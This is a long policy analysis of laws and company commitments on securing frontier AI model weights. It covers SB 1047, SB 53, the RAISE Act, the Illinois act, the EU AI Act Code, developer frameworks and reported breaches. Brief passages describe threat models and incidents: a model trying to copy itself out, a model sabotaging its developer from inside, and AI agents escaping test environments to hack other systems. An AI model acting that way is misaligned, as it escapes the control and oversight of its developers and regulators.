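Regulators can fine a company, take away something it needs, or embarrass it in public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke the licence a power plant needs to operate. HHS runs a website, known as the "wall of shame", that lists health data breaches affecting more than 500 people. Most regulators rarely punish companies. A company that fails a check usually gets a list of faults and a deadline for fixing them, and regulators save the harsher penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

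CFATS, the chemical security programme, had the power to enforce its rules until Congress let it expire. It required high-risk sites to write security plans, and officials reviewed the plans and carried out inspections. By the time it expired, the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some sites no longer found the guidance relevant. CFATS set goals and let sites choose how to meet them. That approach should age well, but the guidance on meeting the goals still needed regular updates.

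The programme's legal authority ended on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul had objected, arguing that "every company has a self-incentive to protect hazardous chemicals", quoted in Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023). He offered to let the bill pass if the Senate added a measure against duplicate federal programmes.

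Companies do have such an incentive, but it covers only their own losses. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of these sites, and they would suffer much of the harm from an attack. The industry also wanted the programme back. The head of the National Association of Chemical Distributors told Axios that companies could not screen workers for terrorist ties without the government.

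Since the lapse, CISA has been unable to inspect sites or make them follow their security plans, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks* reports that within four months the agency had missed hundreds of inspections and been unable to check an estimated 36,000 workers against a terrorist database. Axios had expected Congress to renew the programme that September, but three years after the lapse it had still not returned, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

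Unlike the 2023 reporting order on AI, CFATS had a statute behind it, almost unanimous support in the House, and the backing of the companies it regulated. But the statute had an expiry date, so one senator's objection was enough to stop a quick renewal.

### Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed rules

Prescriptive rules work best where companies do similar things with similar equipment. Businesses that handle payment cards store and send the same kind of data, so PCI DSS can specify network controls and tests in detail. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the prescriptive rules for classified contracts were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Other interviewees thought such rules were too rigid. Prescriptive rules can also encourage a company to complete the list and assume that it is secure.

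Outcome-based rules suit companies that differ from one another. A rule that requires a fence makes sense for an isolated chemical plant, but not for a university laboratory on an open campus, where better locks on the building would do more. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) therefore set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and each site planned how to meet them. But a company can use this freedom to do too little. Officials also have to judge every plan, and two inspectors may disagree about whether the same plan is good enough.

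Risk-informed rules require more of companies that face greater threats. This directs money to where the danger is greatest, but somebody has to assess the danger and keep the assessment up to date. Small healthcare providers struggled to complete the risk assessments that HIPAA requires because they lacked the expertise.

Many regimes mix these approaches. CFATS used the quantity of dangerous chemicals at a site to decide whether to regulate it, and then set outcomes the site had to achieve. PCI DSS prescribes measures, but a company can use a different measure if it shows that the substitute achieves the same objective. A rule on model weights could similarly prescribe a daily limit on outgoing data, but let a developer with heavy customer traffic use another method if a thief would need just as much time to get a full copy out.

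### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues turned these lessons into four models. The strictest would require an act of Congress to turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now relies on voluntary agreements, into a regulator that can set requirements, inspect companies and fine them. Developers would register their models and report how much computing power they used in training. That amount would determine their tier, though the thresholds given are only examples.

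| Tier | Operations used in training | Security | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: high risk | More than 10^26 | Baseline controls, plus protection against state attackers | Regular audits, simulated break-ins by government teams, continuous reporting |
| 2: medium risk | 10^23 to 10^26 | Baseline controls, with a written security plan | Yearly audits |
| 3: low risk | Fewer than 10^23 | Baseline controls | The developer certifies itself |

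Taken literally, the lowest tier would cover even the smallest developers, although Mitch and colleagues suggest that its baseline controls could roughly match RAND's demanding SL3. Elsewhere they say that the law would apply only to developers of high-risk models, so a statute would have to state where the lowest tier begins. Companies in that tier would also vouch for their own security, the method that failed with defence suppliers.

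One sample requirement in the top tier is to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing, copying or tampering with the weights. Mitch and colleagues equate such requirements roughly with SL3 and SL4, but SL4 is meant to stop only most standard operations by leading states. A developer could meet SL4 in full and still break the rule as written if a state made the developer's model a top priority.

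Developers would have to report serious incidents, such as unauthorised access or the removal of data, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would also send the regulator a summary of lesser incidents every quarter. A company may not discover a theft until long after it happens, and the 72 hours start only then.

A developer that failed an inspection would first get time to fix the faults, for example 30 days for critical ones and 90 for moderate ones. If it missed the deadline, it could face fines ranging from $100,000 for violations such as a late incident report to $10 million for repeatedly failing to implement core controls. For systemic failures or wilful negligence, fines would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day until the developer fixed the problem. Total fines might be capped at 2% of annual revenue.

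These sums are small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million a day, so a $10 million fine would equal less than three hours' revenue. The cap of 2% of revenue would also keep fines close to zero for a well-funded developer with no product to sell. The regulator's power to halt training or take a model off the market would be a much stronger threat to both kinds of company.

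The next approach would not need a new law. The White House budget office would extend FedRAMP to AI, so that federal agencies could use only models from authorised developers. An accredited outside assessor would test each developer's security, and authorisation would last for a set period, such as two years. Agencies already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, which lets developers skip some of the required controls on the systems where they build the models, whereas under this scheme assessors would examine the developers themselves.

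The required security would depend on the data the model handles. Models that process personnel data would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3, those that process law enforcement data SL4, and those that process Secret or Top Secret data SL5. But RAND did not consider SL5 possible yet. If the government had applied this requirement immediately, no developer could have qualified for classified work, and officials would have had to grant exceptions or stop using the models for it.

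Under industry certification, developers would form a consortium that writes standards, accredits auditors and publishes a list of certified models. Government representatives could attend but not vote. Companies would join voluntarily but would then have to accept the consortium's decisions. A company that failed to fix its faults could lose its certificate. The payment card industry can enforce its own standard because shops need to accept cards. An AI developer would need little from a consortium except a good reputation, which may not be worth the cost of strict security.

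The last model is self-regulation supported by partnership, in which the government helps with standards, intelligence, security testing and staff vetting but imposes no general duties. Mitch and colleagues rated all four:

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
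| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with partnership | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement. The "high" rating for compliance with mandatory standards is the most doubtful, because HIPAA is mandatory and HHS still found widespread noncompliance. Mandatory standards with few inspectors could easily do worse than federal authorisation with good ones.

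Other experts also had doubts about legal remedies. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 US specialists in AI technology and policy to evaluate 11 categories of legal and policy measures. Overall, the specialists had limited optimism about them. The study's subject was broader than theft and included biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

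### How well the comparisons hold

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than most of these industries, 15 by the Commerce Department's upper estimate. The 60 investigators who could not keep up with a million healthcare organisations would be enough to assign four to each AI developer. Inspectors could get to know each company's systems, and the regulator could adapt its requirements to them. But the regulator would need people who understand both AI and state-level hacking, and the developers want to hire those people too.

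The usual worry about small businesses also matters less here, because the leading AI developers can afford large security teams. In defence, start-ups with fewer than 50 employees complain that security rules shut them out of contracts. For the leading AI developers, a month's delay to research could cost far more than the fines in RAND's example.

Electricity is a useful comparison for AI because one careless company can undermine the precautions of the rest. A careless utility can endanger the whole grid, and a state that wants a frontier model may need to steal from only one developer. Voluntary schemes are therefore weak, because the developer that stays out may be the easiest target. Even mandatory American rules would not cover developers abroad, so a thief might target them instead.

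Few of the eight regimes had to deal with state spies. Card companies mostly face criminals, and the chemical rules were aimed at terrorists. The closest comparisons are the rules for classified contracts and defence suppliers, but those protect the government's own information, which it can stop sharing with a careless company. The government does not own the weights of commercial models, so it has less leverage over their developers. The defence suppliers' record is also discouraging, as some lacked basic protections while handling information that foreign states would want.

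Regulators in other industries can also learn from reported failures. HHS received reports of 64,592 health data breaches in 2022, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. A regulator for model weights might go years without hearing of a theft and not know whether its rules were working. It would have to rely much more on hiring skilled teams to try to steal the weights.

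## 2025 and 2026: security duties in EU and US state law

By the end of 2026, the European Union and three US states had passed laws that address the security of model weights. Such a law can require a developer to describe its security measures, to follow the measures it describes, or to have adequate security.

The table shows what an inspector could prove in three cases if a developer had to publish how many of its employees can make a full copy of its weights.

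| What the developer published | What the inspector finds | Duty to describe | Duty to keep to the description | Duty to be adequately secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 people can copy the weights | Broken | No description to compare | Depends on whether 50 is too many |
| "At most 50 people" | 80 people can | Met | Broken | Depends on whether 80 is too many |
| "At most 500 people" | 500 people can | Met | Met | Probably broken |

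The inspector can prove that the developer broke its promise just by counting accounts. Proving that its security was inadequate is harder, because a regulator has to argue about how many people is too many and needs a basis for that argument. RAND's suggested limit of 20 people at SL3 would help, but RAND offered it as an example, not a standard.

### SB 1047 and the duty to be reasonably secure

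In August 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which would have required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" suited to a model's risks before they began training it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them.

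Those risks included "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as attackers with great expertise and resources who use several routes to get into an organisation's systems and stay there. The definition fits a foreign intelligence service, and perhaps the richest criminal groups. This was an improvement on the 2023 pledges.

The bill would have required each developer to write its own safety and security protocol, rather follow a list of measures set in the law. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer was following it, so a promise of "industry-leading security" would not have been specific enough. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed a yearly statement about it. California's attorney general could have read the protocol and the auditor's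 report without redactions.

Under the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. The comparison would have helped identify a company that was more careless than its peers, but not an industry-wide problem. Because the bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", a court could still have found common practice unreasonable.

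If a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or threatened public safety, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum fine would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for later ones. A court could also have awarded damages or ordered the developer to stop.

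The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the opponents of SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to be adequately secure. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), this duty covers any company with a model on the EU market that took at least 10^25 operations to train, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's.

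Article 55 does not define "adequate", so the Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety and security chapter, but Meta did not.

A signatory first sets a "security goal", which states the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. RAND's SL3 is also meant to stop criminals and insiders, so the minimum goal is similar to SL3's, although the measure on security goals does not mention RAND's levels.

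The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", given the model's current and expected capabilities. A company whose model would be useful to a foreign army should therefore expect states to want it. But the company makes that judgement itself, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, would have to show that the judgement was wrong.

The signatory must then take "appropriate security mitigations to meet the Security Goal". A company may apply stricter measures as a model nears completion. The Code is therefore mainly an outcome-based standard that sets a minimum class of attacker to defend against. The Commission can judge compliance against something more specific than the word "adequate", because the company has stated in writing which attackers it must keep out.

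Companies that do not sign the Code are still bound by Article 55. They have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the Code and explaining the differences. The Commission warns in its guidelines that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta rejected the Code, so it can protect its weights in its own way, but it has to justify its approach against the Code.

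The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. If Anthropic kept earning at its early 2026 rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be nearly $1 billion.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The planned investigations concern those incidents, and nobody has reported that they involve stolen weights.

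They could still affect the protection of weights. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue an exemption for research puts such tests beyond the law's reach. As Kodama and Chen quote it, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the Commission or a court reads that exemption broadly, a developer could argue that Article 55 does not cover a finished model in the months before its release, even though a thief might want that model more than any other.

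### SB 53 and the duty to keep a published promise

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, followed it with a transparency bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells no product could hold the weights of a frontier model and still fall below the revenue threshold.

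A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier framework that describes the developer's approach to ten topics. One of these is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Unreleased" probably refers to any weights the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers use through an app.

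SB 53's wording is close to that of the 2023 White House commitments, but its legal effect is different. If a large developer does not follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Kodama and Chen therefore treat the commitments in a framework as legally binding.

SB 53 sets no standard for how good the security must be. In an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a clause on shutting down models "a disclosure requirement only", in contrast to SB 1047. The clause on model weights changed similarly. SB 1047 required reasonable protections, whereas SB 53 requires a company to describe its protections and then follow that description.

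A company can make its promise easy to keep by making it vague. If its framework limits access to 50 people and an inspector counts 80, the company could be fined. Promising only "strict access controls" carries little of that risk, so the company's lawyers have a reason to remove the details that would make the framework useful.

The company can also change what its framework promises, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A developer that found 80 people with access could cut the number to its published limit of 50, or raise the limit to 80 and explain why. The public would at least see the change, and the company might be embarrassed to announce weaker security.

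The developer can redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53 does not require audits, so the attorney general would probably learn about the 80 accounts from an employee. The law protects staff who report violations if their job is to assess or manage risks, and Kodama and Chen note that California's general whistleblower law protects other employees in the state. An engineer who saw that the company was breaking its published rules could report it without proving that the rules mattered.

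### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment weakened the act considerably.

An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act required each large developer to describe reasonable protections against access to its models, "including by sophisticated actors", in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. It also required yearly audits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act Hochul first signed allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and that the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

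The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies California's clause on weights and its definition of a large developer. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" its security, whereas California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A New York official could therefore object more easily than a California official to a framework that covers weights in one vague paragraph.

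New York also gave an office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules implementing the act. The department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office could try to define "in detail", for example by requiring developers to state which class of attacker they can withstand. The act expressly lets the office consider further reporting and publication requirements, but does not clearly let it set a minimum level of security.

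The final act is weak on verifying compliance. It neither requires audits nor includes its own whistleblower protections, so the office may have to rely largely on what developers choose to publish.

### The Illinois act and its audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It uses the same clause on weights and the same thresholds as California's law. It is the first US law to require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit of their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

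The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes the act as requiring safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 2027. This overstates the text, which will require a developer to carry out the security practices in its framework but does not specify how strong they must be.

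The auditor will report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. An auditor should therefore find and report the 80 accounts, but does not have to judge whether 50 was a sensible limit.

Two details may weaken the audits as a check on security. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models, but the act does not mention expertise in computer security. Someone who is good at testing a chatbot for dangerous answers may know little about stopping spies. The developer can also redact cybersecurity details from the copy of the report it shows the attorney general, whereas SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full report.

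Auditors will see unredacted material, though the developer can require them to read it on site and forbid them to take notes. These precautions are reasonable, but they mean the state will depend heavily on the auditor's judgement.

The table compares the main terms of the five texts.

| Text | Whom it covers | Duty on weights | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Reasonable protection, including against advanced persistent threats | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
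| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of models from 10^25 operations upwards | Adequate protection; signatories must aim to stop at least non-state outsiders and insiders | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Describe security practices and follow them | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | Describe security practices in detail and follow them | $1 million, then $3 million |
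| Illinois act | As in SB 53 | Describe security practices, follow them and have a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

The state fines are tiny for the largest developers. The total could be higher if a state counts many violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing failure to one fine a day. For a company that sells to banks and governments, a public finding that it broke its own security rules would probably hurt more than the fine.

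### Who would hear about a theft

If a developer that has signed the EU's Code discovers that someone has stolen its model weights, it must tell the AI Office within five days. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must explain the root cause and what the company has done about it.

The three state laws would not require the developer to report the theft. Under each law, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If the spies use the model to read stolen emails or write better malware, the developer may never have to tell any of the three states.

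If someone uses the stolen model to make a weapon two years later, the duty to report could apply. Once the developer learned that its model was involved, it would have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. By then the report would be too late to help other developers defend against the same method of theft.

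SB 1047 would have treated the theft itself as an incident if it clearly increased the risk of serious harm, and would have given the developer 72 hours to report it. RAISE originally had a similar rule. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a summary written before the amendment, lists the compromise or release of weights as reportable under the same kind of condition. New York's lawmakers later replaced this definition with California's narrower one.

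This is probably the most damaging gap in the state laws, because regulators need reports of thefts to find out which defences fail. A confidential report would cost a developer very little compared with the security measures. The state laws already keep incident reports out of public records, so a report need not embarrass the company or help other thieves.

Frontier developers below the $500 million threshold also have to report critical incidents, but in all three states the penalty clauses for failing to report cover only large developers.

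### What a regulator could prove after a theft

A company does not break any of the state laws merely because its model is stolen. The attorney general would have to show that the company did not do what its framework promised. That would be easy if the framework promised that two people would approve every access and the thief got in through an account that needed no approval. It would be harder if the framework promised only "robust safeguards", because that is too vague to compare with what the company did.

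In the EU, the legal result of a theft would depend on who the thief was. Theft by an ordinary criminal gang would be good evidence that a signatory had not met its security goal, but not conclusive evidence, since even RAND's SL3 is only *likely* to stop such groups. If a state took the weights, the company could answer that its goal had never included stopping states. The Commission would then have to argue that the company should have expected a state to try, and the company's own tests of the model's abilities could be useful evidence.

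Under SB 1047, California would have had to prove that the protections were unreasonable. Both sides would probably have called expert witnesses, who could have argued over RAND's lists. Such a case would have been slower and less certain than counting accounts, but California could have brought one against a company that made weak promises and kept them all. It cannot do that under SB 53.

### The argument over flexible wording

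*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* called the clause on advanced persistent threats SB 1047's "single biggest flaw". It warned that the bill would cost AI companies money, reduce their productivity, and give their Chinese competitors an advantage. The version of the clause it quoted lacked the word "reasonable", which the bill contained when it passed.

RAND thought in 2024 that no developer could yet stop the most determined nation-states, so every frontier developer would have violated a strict duty to keep them out. Developers can meet a duty to take reasonable precautions against them. The industry could still fairly complain that a company might learn what "reasonable" meant only when a court ruled against it. A duty for a company to follow its own framework is more predictable, since the company knows what it has promised.

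California's lawmakers gave other reasons for a lighter law. In SB 53's findings, they wrote that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them disclosed enough, and that legislation should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Even so, AI companies were divided over the bill, according to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Anthropic supported it early but preferred a federal approach.

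Supporters of stricter law thought the industry had already received plenty of concessions. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that late compromises had somewhat weakened the bill's protections, and called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". The laws that followed in the three states are even lighter than SB 1047.

*Regulating AI Agents* makes a similar criticism of the EU, arguing that the AI Act gives providers a great deal of discretion and industry a large role in setting standards, which could weaken the limits on AI agents. It also argues that governments may struggle to pay for the technical expertise that enforcement needs. Both points apply to the security of model weights. A company that sets its own security goal has a reason to choose one it already meets, and an AI Office without enough security experts would struggle to challenge that choice.

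The case for flexibility is strong for security methods, which change quickly, but much weaker for the attackers that companies must defend against. The EU's Code lets companies choose their own measures but sets a minimum list of attackers they must aim to stop. The states could have added a similar minimum in one sentence without prescribing any methods.

New York's rulemakers may be able to make frameworks more specific, and Illinois's auditors may object to frameworks that are too vague to check. Bills in Congress could override the state laws before the first Illinois audit in 2028. Until then, how well these laws protect model weights will depend mostly on what each company chooses to promise.

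## 2023 to 2026: company security commitments, breaches and current security

The state laws punish a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the exact wording of each framework matters. Companies also revise them often, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026. The table compares it with dated versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

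| Developer | Attacker or level named | What triggers it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Most non-state attackers; SL4 only as advice to the whole industry | Help for novices with chemical or biological weapons; for SL4, help with novel weapons or automated research | No longer promises to meet the stricter level alone |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None; a "High" set of controls | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Reserved the right to relax its rules if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards |
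| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SL2, SL3 or SL4, as recommendations | SL2 for help with weapons or cyberattacks; SL3 for speeding up AI research; SL4 for automating it | Replaced its own levels of 2024 with RAND's |
| Meta, February 2025 | None | Significant help towards a catastrophic attack | First version |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated attacker outside any state | None; the promise covers its Grok models generally | The draft said xAI intended to do this; the final text said it had |

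Google DeepMind is the only one of the five to match each dangerous ability to one of RAND's levels, but it offers the levels as advice for the whole field. OpenAI and Meta don't name the attackers they mean to stop, so after a theft nobody could tell from their frameworks whether the thief was one of them. xAI states in a single sentence that its security is sufficient to prevent such a theft, which is a stronger claim than RAND makes for SL3.

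### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic has published the most about its security, so its promises are the easiest to follow over time. Its first policy, from September 2023, relied on what the company calls if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, including some against theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL).

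In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the specific measures in its ASL-3 requirements with results to achieve. It published its planned measures separately, in a non-binding description, and still lists them on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). They include the approval system for access that it had recommended in 2023, with a hardware key added. The company also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

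Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its report on the activation describes the security measures as protection against "non-state threat actors". It lists limits on outgoing data, two-party authorisation, and control over changes and over the software on staff computers.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 standard. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new one excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. ASL-3 is therefore weaker on this point than RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to stop insiders too.

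Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. ASL-3 addressed the danger that many people would get access to an unguarded model and some would use it to make weapons. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought few employees were capable of stealing the weights. For models that could automate AI research, it worried mainly that the model would sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft.

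This argument is reasonable for a thief who keeps the model private, but weaker for an employee who posts the weights online, since that would immediately give every novice access to a copy without safeguards. The timing also makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic changed its mind about the threat or found that it could not meet the old standard.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company falls short even of the narrower standard. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and the essay points out that these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic runs its models in such companies' data centres, where some of the owners' staff can access the machines. One possible answer is that these people count as sophisticated insiders, so the May 2025 change excluded them. The exclusion would then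 cover people who have never worked for Anthropic, which most readers of the policy would not have guessed from the word "insider".

### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned the idea of meeting fixed levels regardless of what its rivals did. Its new policy separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Its reason is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

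The recommendations include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models pass either of two thresholds. The first concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The second concerns automated research, and models pass it if they could replace a developer's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of AI progress. The company counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

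Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the second threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It advises frontier developers to have roughly SL4 security at that point. Its own plan for that point is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use its models to search those records for signs of theft or sabotage.

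The target date for Anthropic's main security goal also falls after the date when its systems might first automate research. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) calls it plausible that they could do so as soon as early 2027, but the goal, to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, is set for 1 July 2027. The company describes its roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

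One of the research projects tests how people would work on isolated networks, which RAND requires at its highest security level. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, but it had done little work on the accompanying physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

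In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi says he takes such policies "seriously" but no longer literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky but has not technically crossed a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release. If he is right, the frameworks are a fair guide to what companies worry about but don't reliably predict what they will do on a given date.

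### Breaches and prosecutions

None of the known incidents at these companies involved a confirmed theft of weights.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024 and found that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach was therefore not public when OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023.

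The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, also concerned know-how. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with companies in China. The indictment covered more than 500 files. Prosecutors said he copied text from Google's documents into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He was not charged with stealing any model's weights, and a limit on outgoing data designed to stop the transfer of terabytes of weights would not have blocked a few hundred documents.

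Inc. Russia reports that in 2025 OpenAI cut its internal systems off from the internet by default to protect its model weights, and let employees see only the projects they had permission to work on. OpenAI also introduced biometric checks and hired security experts with military backgrounds.

In April 2026 outsiders used one of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos Preview, without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks. The contractors could question the model but took no weights. Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip and closed it the same day.

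Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* appears to describe the same incident. In its account, the group guessed the model's online location from the names Anthropic had used for earlier models. The group had learned those names from a hack of Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers.

The security start-up Cathedral said in October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting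 flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

The intrusion does not show that Cathedral could have reached the weights, since a developer can keep them on separate systems. But internal messages can help a thief by revealing who has access to the weights and whom those people trust.

On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot. The engineer pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. If the accusation is true, the device could have recorded research plans and other know-how, which controls on the weights would not protect.

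### The December 2026 assessment

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. In an account carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who dealt with AI companies as a White House adviser in 2023, said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

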